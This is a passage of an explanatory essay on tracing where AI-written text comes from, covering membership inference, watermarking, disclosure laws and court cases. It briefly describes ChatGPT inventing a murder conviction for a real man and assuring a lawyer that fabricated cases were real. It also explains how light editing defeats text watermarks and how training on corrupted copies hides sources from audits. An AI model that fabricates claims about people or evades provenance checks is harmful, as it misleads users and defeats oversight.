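The simplest test of whether a model was trained on a document uses the model's loss. Training lowers the loss on the training text, so an unusually low loss suggests that the document was included. Some documents are easy to predict anyway, so better tests subtract the loss of a second model that wasn't trained on the document. These tests need probabilities that providers of commercial models often withhold. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Membership Inference with Simple N-Gram Coverage* (2025) describes a test that needs only the model's output. It gives the model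 the opening of a document, collects several continuations, and measures how closely they match the real one.

Many early tests of whether a document was in a model's training set looked more accurate than they were. Researchers had often used old documents as members and newer ones as non-members, so a program could tell the two groups apart by date or style without consulting the model.

To get around this, Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026), in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, assembled 7,814 pairs of similar documents and chose one from each pair at random. They then repeated a stage of training for the billion-weight version of OLMo 2, with the chosen documents swapped into that stage's 50 billion tokens of data. Ai2 had already released a model from the same stage without those swaps, which gave them an almost ideal comparison.

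One experiment focused on 4,832 pairs of documents that were new to the model, which was then trained once on the chosen document in each pair. In 85% of these pairs, the chosen document's probability rose more than its partner's, so training on a document even once does have an effect. But the effect is small compared with the ordinary variation between documents. When the test used one threshold for all documents, set to wrongly flag 1% of those outside the training data, it caught only 3.8% of those the model had trained on.

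A positive result on this test therefore multiplies the odds by 3.8. If 5% of the documents under suspicion were in the training data, 17% of those flagged would have been in it. If only 0.2% were, the figure would be 0.8%. The test also relies on a comparison model that no outsider has. Without one, none of the tests caught more than 1.6% of the documents that were in the training data.

Repetition makes members much easier to detect, and the test identified 79% of them when the model had trained on each scientific paper eight times. Whole collections are also easier to detect than single documents. With 13 matched pairs, the test had an 80% chance of detecting that the model had trained on the set. But a publisher would need suitable non-members for comparison. Scientific papers that Banaei and colleagues had *not* added also became more probable, probably because the model had trained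 on so many similar papers, and this shift was larger than the effect of adding a paper. A publisher without matched papers could easily mistake the shift for proof that the model had trained on its work.

*Detectable Only Where It Is Confounded* reports a more pessimistic result. It counted exact copies of 747 sentences from six novels in the training data of two model families, then checked whether the family that had seen a sentence more often gave it a lower loss. The rank correlation was about −0.08, where −1 would be a perfect relation and 0 none. A simple loss test did much better on famous lines with a median of about 1,200 copies, but both families had seen those lines often, so the test could not separate the effect of the copies from that of fame. The gap between this result and the 79% for eight copies probably comes from differences in the texts and models tested. Banaei and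 colleagues tested whole papers with a nearly identical model for comparison, whereas this paper compared two quite different families on sentences of 10 to 16 words.

*Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained* (2024) makes the general objection that, to prove a model trained on a text, an accuser has to show that the test would rarely give a positive result if the model hadn't. This requires knowing how the same model would have scored without the text, and an outsider can't train that model. Banaei and colleagues could approximate this comparison only because Ai2 had published its data, its recipe and its own version of the model.

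Even a test that never failed wouldn't fully answer the administrator's question. It might show that a certain textbook on hospital statistics was in the training data, but not that the textbook influenced the 30-day sentence.

### Completing a text that was not there

A model that continues a long passage word for word is unlikely to have done so by chance, but this doesn't prove that the passage was in its training data. Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, trained models of up to 2.8 billion weights and collected 50-token passages that a model could complete exactly from the first 25 tokens. They then deleted every exact copy of these passages from the data and trained new models from scratch. The new models still completed up to 40% of the deleted passages.

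The researchers looked up a few of the passages the model could still reproduce and found near-copies in the training data every time. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025), which repeated the experiment on OLMo 2, found that many of the passages its model had memorised were software licences and other boilerplate, which appear on the web in many slightly different versions. When Liu and colleagues deleted any stretch of text that shared even five consecutive tokens with a passage, the share the model could still reproduce fell to about 1%, and those were increasingly simple patterns, such as counting in Roman numerals. Liu and colleagues found no case where a model had composed something original that happened to match.

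If a model completes a passage exactly, that is strong evidence that it trained on something very like the passage. It is weaker evidence of training on a particular document, since the model may have learned the words from a near-copy on another site.

Liu and colleagues also showed that someone could exploit this. They took texts too recent for the models to have seen, including part of a New York Times article, and created up to 2,000 damaged versions of each. In some they replaced tokens at regular intervals with random ones, and in others they switched letters between upper and lower case. No version kept a long enough run of the original for a check of overlapping tokens to detect. After a little further training on the damaged versions, models could often reproduce the original. Even a model with half a billion weights completed one text word for word after training on versions with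 about half the tokens replaced.

An exact search of that training data would find no source for the article, even though the model learned the article only from that data. A provider that trained on such versions could truthfully report that its data contained no copy.

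## What providers must disclose, and what it says about a given text

The European Union and California both require providers to describe their training data publicly, but only by dataset and website. A separate EU rule requires providers to mark the text their models generate so that a machine can recognise it. Neither kind of disclosure would show which documents a generated sentence came from, or whether the provider trained on damaged copies of an article.

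### What the training-data summaries list

Article 53(1)(d) of the EU AI Act requires anyone who offers a general-purpose AI model in the EU to publish a summary of its training content. Slaughter and May's *How to train your GPAI model*, written while officials were still drafting the summary template, states that the duty would begin on 2 August 2025. According to the Act's preamble, the summary should be comprehensive rather than technically detailed, mainly so that copyright holders and others can enforce their rights.

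The European Commission's template has three parts. In the first, providers identify the model and give the amount of training data in very broad bands, the highest of which, for text, is anything over 10 trillion tokens. In the second, they list their sources. They must name large public datasets, but can describe licensed and other private data in general terms. They must also say whether they trained on users' data or on text from other models. The third part covers how they respected copyright opt-outs and removed illegal content.

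For text collected from the web, the provider names its crawlers (the programs that copied the pages), says when they ran, and lists the top 10% of internet domains by the amount of content taken. Smaller companies can list the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer. A provider that had copied pages from 5 million domains would list 500,000. A national newspaper could look itself up, but a small clinic's website would almost certainly be among the 4.5 million left out. Even for a listed domain, the summary doesn't show which pages the provider kept or whether any of them influenced a particular answer.

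OpenAI's *EU AI Act* help page says the company publishes these summaries for its general-purpose models. For the first year, the EU's AI Office had no power to enforce the rule. The Apache Software Foundation's *EU AI Act and copyright* dates the office's enforcement powers from 2 August 2026. Providers of models that were already on the market in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, so a missing summary for an older model doesn't yet mean that its provider has broken the law.

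According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* (Uuk, 2026), providers that signed the copyright chapter of the EU's code of practice for these models have also promised to tell copyright holders which crawlers they use. This information is more useful for keeping a website out of future models than for finding out what existing models were trained on.

California's law, AB 2013, has applied since 1 January 2026 and covers generative AI systems released since 2022. Developers must disclose a "high-level summary" of the datasets that covers twelve items, including the datasets' sources or owners, the number of data points (a range will do), the dates of collection, and whether the data contain personal information or copyrighted work. A developer can answer the copyright question for a whole dataset with one word, which wouldn't tell an author whose work was in it. The law sets no penalty of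 its own, but Elon Musk's company xAI sued California over it in December 2025, arguing that it forces developers to give away trade secrets.

Most large developers disclose little beyond what the law requires. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, by researchers at Stanford and other universities, scores companies on 100 questions about how they build their models and what happens after release. In the December 2025 edition, 13 companies averaged 41 points, down from 58 the year before, though the researchers had changed many of the questions. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14 each. Training data was among the subjects companies disclosed least about. A high score doesn't make a model's text traceable, because the questions cover the company's practices rather than particular outputs.

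The summaries are still useful to someone who already suspects that a provider used their work. For example, a positive membership-inference test is more convincing if the summary lists the domain of the author's publisher.

### The duty to mark generated text

Article 50(2) of the AI Act requires providers to mark synthetic text, images, audio and video in a machine-readable format and make them detectable as artificial. The marking must be effective, robust and reliable only "as far as this is technically feasible", a qualification that matters a great deal for text. The duty took effect on 2 August 2026, but an amending regulation gave systems already on the EU market a grace period, which ended on 2 December (Ball, 2026, *Your AI Content Is Getting a Hidden Watermark*). Breaches can cost a large company up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (Jarovsky,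 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*).

Google was already marking most of the text its models generate. Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft have also accepted the EU's code of practice on marking, which exempts very short text, according to Information Age's *Anthropic's Claude to watermark AI-generated text*. Anthropic promised in August to add its watermark to older Claude models over the following months, and OpenAI started marking text from ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex for eligible EU users in October.

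On the day the grace period ended, Byrne (2026) reported in *Despite the EU AI Act’s watermarking rule, AI firms struggle* that large technology companies were struggling to let people check whether a text came from their tools. Scott Aaronson, a former OpenAI researcher who proposed an early watermark for language models in 2022, told Byrne he was "gratified" by the law but "disappointed" that the public had no effective way to detect the marks. Without a public detector, outsiders also can't easily tell which providers met the deadline.

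### How a watermark changes the choice of words

A language model can often choose between several words that would work equally well. *Claude watermark marks more than the EU AI Act asks* (Stan, 2026) describes the simplest kind of watermark, in which a secret key splits these words into two groups and the program nudges the model towards one group. This is often called the green-list method, after the name for the favoured group. The split changes with the preceding text, so the model doesn't avoid the same words throughout. A detector with the key can reconstruct each split and count how many words came from the green list.

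Claude uses a version of SynthID-Text, a watermarking method from Google DeepMind. According to Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026), the watermark changes only the source of the randomness used to choose between words. In Anthropic's example, "The weather today was cold and…" could continue with "overcast" or "grey".

A simplified version of the method shows how this can leave a detectable pattern. Suppose the model gives each of the two words a probability of 50%. The program draws two candidates at random with those probabilities, so it may draw the same word twice. It then uses the key and the last few words of the text to give every word in the vocabulary a score of 0 or 1, as if by tossing a coin. The program writes the candidate with the higher score, or picks one at random if they tie.

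If "overcast" scores 1 and "grey" scores 0, the program writes "grey" only when it has drawn "grey" twice, which happens a quarter of the time, so "overcast" appears 75% of the time in this context. After different preceding words, the scores may be the other way round, and over many contexts each word still appears half the time. The watermark can therefore influence individual choices without making the model prefer "overcast" to "grey" overall.

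The two words have different scores half the time, and the chosen word then scores 1 with a probability of 75%. When their scores are the same, the chosen word is equally likely to score 1 or 0. So the average score is

½ × 0.75 + ½ × 0.5 = 0.625

Ordinary text, written without the key, averages 0.5 per choice. The detector adds up the scores and checks whether the total is too high to be a coincidence. Over 200 choices like this one, ordinary text averages 100, with a standard deviation of √(200 × ½ × ½), or about 7. A detector that flags every total of 117 or more therefore has a false-positive rate of about 1%. Watermarked text averages 125, and the detector would flag about 89% of it.

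With 100 such choices, the detector would catch just under 60% of watermarked texts at the same false-positive rate. SynthID-Text compares more candidates over several rounds, so its signal per word is stronger than this version's, but it also needs a reasonable amount of text.

How much of the watermark a text carries depends less on its length than on how often the model had a real choice of next word. After "Isaac Newton's most famous work was called Principia", the next word will almost certainly be "Mathematica", so the watermark cannot influence the choice. Code, arithmetic and quotation also leave few choices, so "The clinic treated 40 patients in 2025" would carry very little of the watermark if the model were quoting it from a source.

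#### Does it make the writing worse?

Some critics say that any influence on word choice must lower quality. *AI Is Watermarking Its Own Words*, by the law firm ArentFox Schiff, describes the basic criticism, which is that a model should choose the word that fits best and watermarking gives up precision to make text traceable.

The objection that watermarking lowers the quality of text is fair against the green-list method, which can push the model from a better word to a slightly worse one. It is weaker against a method that leaves each word's overall probability unchanged, since a model without a watermark also picks at random among the likely words. Anthropic reports no effect on quality in its own tests. It also cites an experiment in which Google DeepMind watermarked some responses from its Gemini models and found no significant difference in users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.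 These ratings could miss a small loss that matters only to careful writers, but they would probably have shown a large one.

Uuk reports that Kalina Bontcheva, who co-chaired the drafting of the EU's marking code, said quality suffers only in very short texts. After discussions with the major providers, she and her colleagues set the length threshold at 200 tokens, or about 150 words.

### What OpenAI's tests found

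*OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change* (Rijo, 2026) reports OpenAI's own tests of its watermark, textGrain, at a target false-positive rate of 1%. In text about psychology, the detector caught roughly 80% of watermarked 200-token passages and roughly 95% of 400-token passages. OpenAI described detection as "substantially lower" for mathematics and other text with less flexible wording. It also said textGrain matched or beat the other methods it tried, including SynthID for text, but gave no figures for that comparison.

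The 17% in Rijo's headline is how often the detector still found the watermark after a quarter of the words had changed. The fall seems too steep for an edit that leaves three words in four alone. In the simplified version above, the reason would be that each word's score depends on the words before it. If the score uses the four preceding words, the detector can recover it only when all five words are still there. When an editor replaces a quarter of the words at random, the share of scores that survive is

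0.75 × 0.75 × 0.75 × 0.75 × 0.75 ≈ 24%

Detection across 200 choices would then fall from 89% to about 7%. OpenAI's method may work differently, and real editors tend to change whole phrases, which lowers detection less than changing the same number of scattered words.

*Robustness Assessment and Enhancement of Text Watermarking for Google’s SynthID* (2025) found the same weakness in the method Claude's watermark is based on. Detection dropped sharply when the researchers translated the text or even lightly paraphrased it. They propose adding a second signal tied to the text's meaning, which should better survive rewording. Anthropic expects that light editing won't completely remove its watermark. This may well be true, but the remaining pattern can be too faint to reach the detector's threshold.

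### How often a positive result is right

Suppose a publisher could test 10,000 manuscripts of about 200 tokens each, and 2% of them carried OpenAI's watermark. At an 80% detection rate, the test would find 160 of the 200 marked texts. At a 1% false-positive rate, it would also flag 98 of the 9,800 unmarked texts. Only 160 of the 258 positive results, or 62%, would be correct.

The result depends much more on how common marked text is than on improving detection from 80% to 95%:

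| Texts that carry the mark | Marked texts detected | Positive results that are right | Negative results that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 80% | 62% | 0.4% |
| 2% | 95% | 66% | 0.1% |
| 2% | 17% | 26% | 1.7% |
| 20% | 80% | 95% | 4.8% |
| 50% | 80% | 99% | 17% |

The third row uses the detection rate after editing. Anyone who wants to hide their use of a model can edit the text, so this row fits a publisher looking for dishonest authors better than the first row does, and most of the people the publisher accused would be innocent.

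Lowering the false-positive rate would help, but it would mean missing more marked texts. The publisher could also ask for drafts and notes before accusing anyone, which is sensible after any positive result.

In this table, a negative result counts as wrong only if the text carries OpenAI's watermark. Text with a correct negative result could still come from another company's model, an older model, or ChatGPT in a country where OpenAI doesn't add the watermark. People who run an open model on their own computer can usually leave the watermark out. A negative result is therefore poor evidence that a person wrote the text.

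### Who can run the test

The publisher probably couldn't run this test. OpenAI accepts applications for access from researchers and expert organisations and decides on them one at a time. Abu-Fadel (2026) notes in *OpenAI starts text watermarking in ChatGPT and Codex for EU users* that a newsroom could qualify, but ordinary users can't paste in a text and check it. Anthropic said in August that it would soon offer a detection service. In late November, Stellman (2026) wrote in *Claude Watermarks Your Words, and You Can't Check Them (Yet)* that most people still couldn't test for Claude's watermark.

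OpenAI says it restricts access because of the risk of missed watermarks and false positives. The odds above show that this is a real problem, particularly if teachers or employers took a positive result as proof. Security is another reason to be careful, since someone with unlimited access to a detector could keep editing a text until it passed, and someone with the key could write text that appeared to come from the provider's model.

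But if the detector is secret, only the provider can test a text. ArentFox Schiff points out that nobody can independently confirm the result, and that neither the writer nor the reader of a text can see whether it has a watermark. If a newspaper and a provider disagreed about whether the provider's model had written a defamatory paragraph, the newspaper would have to rely on a test run by its opponent. A court could appoint an expert to inspect the detector in confidence, which would solve this problem for people who can afford to go to court.

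Ball calls the EU's approach "Machine-Only Transparency" because a provider can comply fully while the person reading the text learns nothing. OpenAI has a public verification tool for images and audio, but the company treats text differently because of "how easily it can be rewritten, translated, or edited" (quoted in Rijo).

### When the model only edited the text

Article 50(2) doesn't apply when a system performs "an assistive function for standard editing" or doesn't substantially alter the user's text or its meaning. The Commission gives correcting grammar as an example of exempt editing. But Anthropic's watermark operates on everything Claude writes, including the full text it writes out again when it proofreads. Stan criticised Anthropic in August for marking exempt text. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) warned that press officers who used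 Claude to clean up their own press releases could give those releases an AI signature.

The day after Stan's article, Anthropic explained that when Claude corrects only grammar and punctuation, nearly all the words are the writer's, so the watermark can affect only a handful of corrections. This may be too little to detect. The explanation fits how the method works, since the next word is largely fixed when a model is copying a sentence. Stan is right that Anthropic doesn't switch the watermark off for proofreading, but a light proofread will probably not produce a positive result.

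Translation is a better example for the critics. Claude chooses every word of a translation, so the text carries the full watermark even if a person wrote the original and the meaning hasn't changed. A heavy edit could also produce a clear signal, and Anthropic acknowledges that the watermark can't distinguish text Claude wrote from text it heavily edited. In Techdirt's *The EU Wanted A Deepfake Detector. It Got An AI Scarlet Letter* (2026), Mike Masnick compares the mark to a badge of shame. How much shame it brings depends on how readers react, but people who write in a second language and ask a model to polish or translate their work have the most reason to worry.

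OpenAI's *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* is more hesitant about text watermarking than Anthropic's explanation. It calls watermarking an early technology with significant limitations and says views about its benefits are still developing. OpenAI therefore limits automatic marking to the EU and lets business customers elsewhere choose. Anthropic marks Claude's text worldwide because it has no lasting way to restrict the watermark to one region.

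### A mark on the clinic's four sentences

The four sentences about the clinic contain only about two dozen words, far too few for detection to work. If they were part of a two-page paper written by the same model, a detector might give the paper a high score, which would show that the model had probably been involved. The score would not show that the first sentence came from the annual report, that the second was a calculation, or that nothing supported the claim about infection. The watermark is in the model's choices between equally good words, and the model makes those choices the same way whether a statement is true or invented.

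The detector also wouldn't identify the administrator, because neither OpenAI's watermark nor Anthropic's contains information about the user or the conversation. This protects people's privacy, but it means a board couldn't use the watermark to find the person it would want to question. Anthropic adds that the watermark has no bearing on who is legally responsible for the text.

Another part of Article 50 deals with that person more directly. It requires publishers to tell readers when a text is AI-generated if the text informs the public about matters of public interest, so an AI-written novel needs no label. A news article written entirely by a model doesn't need one either, provided that a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility. Stan finds it odd that the article can go unlabelled while a proofread email carries a watermark. But the exemption makes sense as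 a rule about accountability, because readers have an editor who must answer for the article, and not just a label disclosing that a machine wrote it, even if that editor has no idea where the model got a particular sentence.

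## Do traces lead people to check, correct or answer for the text?

An editor who has to answer for an article has a good reason to check it. Most readers have far less at stake, and a trace helps them only if they look at it.

### Citations that few readers open

In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) had 303 people ask a chatbot ten questions of their own and rate their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. Depending on the group, each answer came with no citations, one or five. The links came from outside the model. For some participants, a program searched Google for pages that matched the finished answer and attached the top results. Others got random links from earlier participants' questions.

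Answers without citations scored 7.73 for trust on average, compared with 8.10 for answers with one citation and 8.17 for those with five, so the first citation accounted for nearly all of the gain. According to the paper's summary, trust rose even when the citations were random, but the direct evidence for this is weak. In the main analysis, a citation raised trust by about 0.39 points and its being random lowered trust by 0.27, which would leave a gain of about 0.12, small enough to be chance. The study's design supports the claim better. Participants saw only a bracketed number until they moved the mouse over it, which they did for 193 of the 1,976 answers with citations. Since they mostly couldn't tell a random link from a relevant one, most of the extra trust must have come from seeing the bracketed numbers.

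Ding and colleagues counted moving the mouse over a citation number as a check, although this revealed only a web address. Participants who checked an answer tended to trust it less, perhaps because they already doubted it. When they checked a random citation, they trusted the answer no more than people trusted answers without citations (7.55 against 7.73, a difference that could be due to chance). But they rated the chatbot's later answers no lower than before, so someone who finds one bad citation in a paper about the clinic may still accept the next one.

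People seem to check even less outside studies of trust. Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025) analysed the browsing of 900 US adults in March 2025. When a results page had an AI summary, they clicked a link in the summary on 1% of visits. They clicked an ordinary search result on 8% of those visits, compared with 15% of visits to pages without a summary. They were also more likely to stop browsing after seeing a page with a summary (26% against 16%).

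The comparison doesn't prove that the summaries caused the difference. Full questions produced summaries more often than short searches did, and a person with a simple question may need only a short answer. Pew also had to run the searches again in April to see what the summaries said, and it recorded only the first three links in each. Correcting for these problems would hardly raise the 1% figure to a large one. Readers who behave like this would almost never notice the unsupported claims that Oumi later found in Google's summaries.

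A notice that a model helped to write a text may prompt some checking. In *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?*, Prajod, Cools and colleagues (2026) gave people short news articles and let them spend a token to see the headline and publisher of the source. The 34 people in the analysis spent 0.31 tokens per article with no notice, 0.42 with a one-line notice and 0.46 with a detailed one. But everyone read the articles without notices first, so part of the rise may come from growing used to the tokens. When asked why they had looked, more people mentioned interest in the topic than trust. The researchers excluded six other participants who had missed or skipped a notice despite instructions to read it.

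### Less trust, same edits

Readers might act on traces more often if a tool did most of the checking for them. In *PaperTrail*, Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues (2026) built an interface that splits a model's answer into claims and matches them with claims in the source papers. It shows which of the answer's claims have no match and which relevant claims from the papers the answer left out.

Twenty-six researchers and engineers at NASA each edited two AI-written drafts of about 300 words, based on four papers about Mars exploration. They used PaperTrail for one draft and an ordinary interface for the other, where clicking a sentence showed a passage from the source.

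With PaperTrail, participants' trust in the model fell from 4.22 to 3.68 on a seven-point scale, but their editing barely changed. On a scale where 1 means no edits, the average was 0.75 with PaperTrail and 0.73 without it. Their confidence in the finished text didn't change significantly either.

Participants' comments suggest why. They had about 20 minutes per draft, PaperTrail took around 90 seconds to answer a new question, and its panels were cramped on a laptop. One wrote, "I depended on the AI more because of the short time constraint." The participants were also unpaid volunteers working on unfamiliar papers, and nobody was going to rely on the result. An editor with a board meeting the next day would be just as short of time but have a stronger reason to get the text right.

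The measure of editing may also have missed the most important corrections. Deleting "Most readmissions were for infection" from a 300-word paper would change less than 2% of it, but would help the hospital board more than any other edit. Martin-Boyle and colleagues didn't assess the quality of the edits, so PaperTrail's users may have made better corrections without making more of them. The study does show that people can come to trust a model less and still keep most of what it wrote. The readers who benefited from Zhang and colleagues' display of verified claims had an easier task because they didn't have to rewrite anything.

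### The cost of admitting that a model helped

The administrator could tell the board that a model wrote the four sentences. In *The transparency dilemma*, the management researchers Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann report 13 experiments, in all of which participants had less trust in people who disclosed using AI than in people who didn't. Ober (2025), in *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows*, gives some figures from the experiments, which had more than 5,000 participants. Students' trust fell by 16% when a professor disclosed using AI for grading, investors' trust in a firm fell by 18% when its advertisements disclosed AI use, and clients' trust in graphic designers fell by 20% when the designers disclosed it.

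Softer wording didn't remove the penalty for disclosing AI use, even when people said they had used AI only for proofreading or that a human had reviewed its work. It made no difference whether disclosure was voluntary or compulsory. The penalty was smaller among people who liked technology and thought AI was accurate, and larger when someone else exposed the use of AI.

This last result is an argument for honesty only if exposure is likely enough. If disclosure lowers readers' trust in a writer by 20% and exposure lowers it by 30%, a writer who cares only about trust should keep quiet unless the chance of exposure is above two-thirds (20 ÷ 30). It is probably far lower. Even OpenAI's own detector caught only 17% of its marked texts after editing, and hardly anyone can run it. At a 17% chance of exposure, the average loss from keeping quiet would be 17% even if exposure destroyed all trust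 in the writer, which is still less than the 20% lost by disclosing.

Plenty of people disclose AI use because they think they should, and disclosure doesn't always reduce trust. In the news experiment, a one-line notice left trust roughly unchanged, and only the detailed notice lowered it, mainly for lifestyle articles. Prajod and colleagues also describe an earlier study in which readers trusted articles labelled as AI-generated less, but listing their sources reduced the effect. This is some evidence that traces could reduce the trust people lose by disclosing. With only a bare notice, readers can't tell a quotation from a guess, so it is reasonable for them to discount the whole text.

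How much AI use a writer discloses also matters. *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers* (2026) found that models reviewing scientific papers didn't mark them down for disclosing AI assistance, but every model marked them down for disclosing that AI had done all the work.

Many authors' AI disclosures contain little that readers can use. Mohapatra and Pruthi (2026), in *Expectations and Practices around AI Disclosure in CS Research*, collected 13,867 disclosures from papers at two computer science conferences. They also surveyed 109 researchers, 71% of whom expected a disclosure to state that the authors take responsibility for the work. Only 23% of the disclosures at one conference did so, and 2% at the other. Nearly all the disclosures at the first conference mentioned using AI to edit the text, which respondents thought hardly needed disclosing.

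The same disclosure statement appeared word for word in 95 submissions, and overlapping authorship didn't account for the repetition. In it, authors say they used the model only to polish the language and take full responsibility for the content. The same words can't be a careful account of how 95 different papers were written. Participants in *AI Disclosure with DAISY* (2026) often described disclosure as an honour system because nobody verifies the statements, and one planned to "keep it high level". A record made during writing would be harder to copy from another paper.

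### Nine song lyrics in Munich

A court can make a company answer questions whether or not readers are curious. In Bovens's definition, this is the first part of accountability. The court can then pass judgement and impose consequences. The Munich case about memorised text shows what a trace can add to this process.

GEMA, which collects royalties for composers, lyricists and music publishers in Germany, sued OpenAI over nine song lyrics. Hogan Lovells' *GEMA v. OpenAI* describes GEMA's claim that ChatGPT reproduced substantial parts of the lyrics when prompted, which GEMA took as a sign that OpenAI had trained on them. In November 2025 a Munich court largely agreed. It found that the models contained the lyrics in a form that users could retrieve, and it treated this memorisation itself as copying, according to the law firm's longer summary, *GEMA v. OpenAI (Regional Court Munich I)*.

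The evidence was the resemblance between the model's output and the lyrics, which couldn't show which copy of a lyric the model had learned from. Neither GEMA nor the court needed to know this, because every website that carries a lyric carries the same protected work. An author like Smith, whose ideas came back in different words, would have had no comparable evidence to present in court.

According to the European Audiovisual Observatory (2026), the court ordered OpenAI to stop reproducing the nine lyrics in the model and in its outputs, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each breach, and to compensate GEMA. OpenAI must also report how far it reproduced the lyrics and how much it earned from doing so. Some of the explanation was therefore due only after the judgement. Bird & Bird's *Landmark ruling of the Munich Regional Court (GEMA v OpenAI)* notes that the court knew how hard it is to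 remove training data from a finished model, but still left it to the provider to prevent further infringements, for example by filtering outputs.

GEMA lost on one point, its claim that ChatGPT violated songwriters' personality rights when it produced altered versions of their lyrics and attributed them to the songwriters. The court didn't consider the hallucinated changes serious enough, according to the law firm MME (2026).

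OpenAI appealed in December 2025. On 31 July 2026, while that appeal was still pending, the same court largely sided with GEMA against Suno, a company whose AI generates music. *KI-Urteil* (2026) reports that Suno denied copying songs directly but admitted using "Forever Young", one of the six songs in dispute, while developing its system. This admission was clearer evidence that Suno had used the song than any tool for estimating influence could have given the court. The court also ordered Suno to disclose its profits. This ruling isn't final either.

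GEMA needed a trace to win against OpenAI, but only the simplest kind, which anyone with the lyrics and a ChatGPT account could produce.

### A birthday and a murder that never happened

The Austrian privacy organisation noyb has asked for the kind of trace that GEMA did not need. EU data protection law requires organisations to keep personal data accurate. It also requires them to give people who ask any available information about where they got data about them.

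In April 2024, noyb complained to the Austrian regulator on behalf of a public figure whose date of birth ChatGPT kept getting wrong. According to noyb, OpenAI said it couldn't correct the date, and its reply to the person's request for information named no sources. Models often invent birthdays, so there may have been no source to name. In that case, OpenAI could have honestly explained that the model guessed, without tracing anything.

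A second complaint, in March 2025, concerned a much more serious error. Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian with no criminal record, had asked ChatGPT who he was. It answered that he had murdered two of his sons, tried to kill the third and received a 21-year prison sentence. The answer correctly gave his home town and the number and sex of his children. noyb asked the Norwegian regulator to fine OpenAI and order it to delete the false output and adjust the model. By then ChatGPT could search the web and no longer called Holmen a murderer, but noyb argued that the false information might still be in the model.

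Holmen didn't need a trace to show that the story was false, and a regulator could reach a judgement and impose a fine without a trace because the duty of accuracy doesn't depend on where an error came from. But a trace might have helped explain the error by showing whether the model had mixed Holmen up with a real murderer or made up the crime, which could help OpenAI prevent similar errors. The law's wording gives providers little reason to look for the cause, since a company that keeps no record of sources has little "available information" to hand over.

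The Austrian regulator passed the first complaint to its Irish counterpart because OpenAI has its European base in Dublin. In March 2025, nearly a year after noyb filed the complaint, the Irish regulator said it was still dealing with the case. By then, the complaint had produced neither a judgement nor an explanation of where the wrong birthday came from, a delay due more to institutions than to technology.

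### Court filings that cite invented cases

Judges have moved much faster against lawyers. In *Mata v. Avianca*, a personal injury suit against an airline, two New York lawyers filed a brief citing fake court decisions generated by ChatGPT. One of them had asked ChatGPT whether a case was real and got the answer yes. Neither the airline's lawyers nor the judge could find the decisions. In June 2023 the judge fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000 and ordered them to write to the real judges whose names appeared on the fake opinions.

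Nobody needed to look inside the model, because a legal citation names a source, with a court and a date, that anyone with access to a legal database can look up. The infection sentence is harder to expose because it names no source to look up.

The lawyers had to explain under oath how the cases got into the brief. The judge based his decision on the rule that lawyers must make reasonable inquiries before they sign a filing. He did not object to the use of a reliable AI tool. He weighed heavily against the two lawyers that they had stood by the cases after others questioned them, and wrote that the matter would have looked quite different if they had owned up early. Courts can thus make silence less attractive. A nonexistent case is easy to discover, and the judge treated concealment as a further offence.

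The fine didn't stop other lawyers from doing the same. By the end of 2025, a public database kept by the legal researcher Damien Charlotin listed hundreds of decisions worldwide about invented material in court filings. Some judges had turned to harsher penalties. In July 2025, a federal judge in Alabama removed three lawyers from a case, *Johnson v. Dunn*, reprimanded them publicly and referred them to the state bar. Only one of them had used ChatGPT, but the other two had let their names go on the filings without checking the citations.

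In September 2025 a California appeals court fined a lawyer $10,000 in *Noland v. Land of the Free*. Of the 23 quotations from earlier cases in his opening brief, 21 were fabricated. He had asked ChatGPT to improve his draft, run the result through other AI tools to look for errors, and filed it without reading it again. The court refused the opposing lawyers' request that he pay their costs, partly because they hadn't noticed the fabricated quotations until the judges pointed them out.
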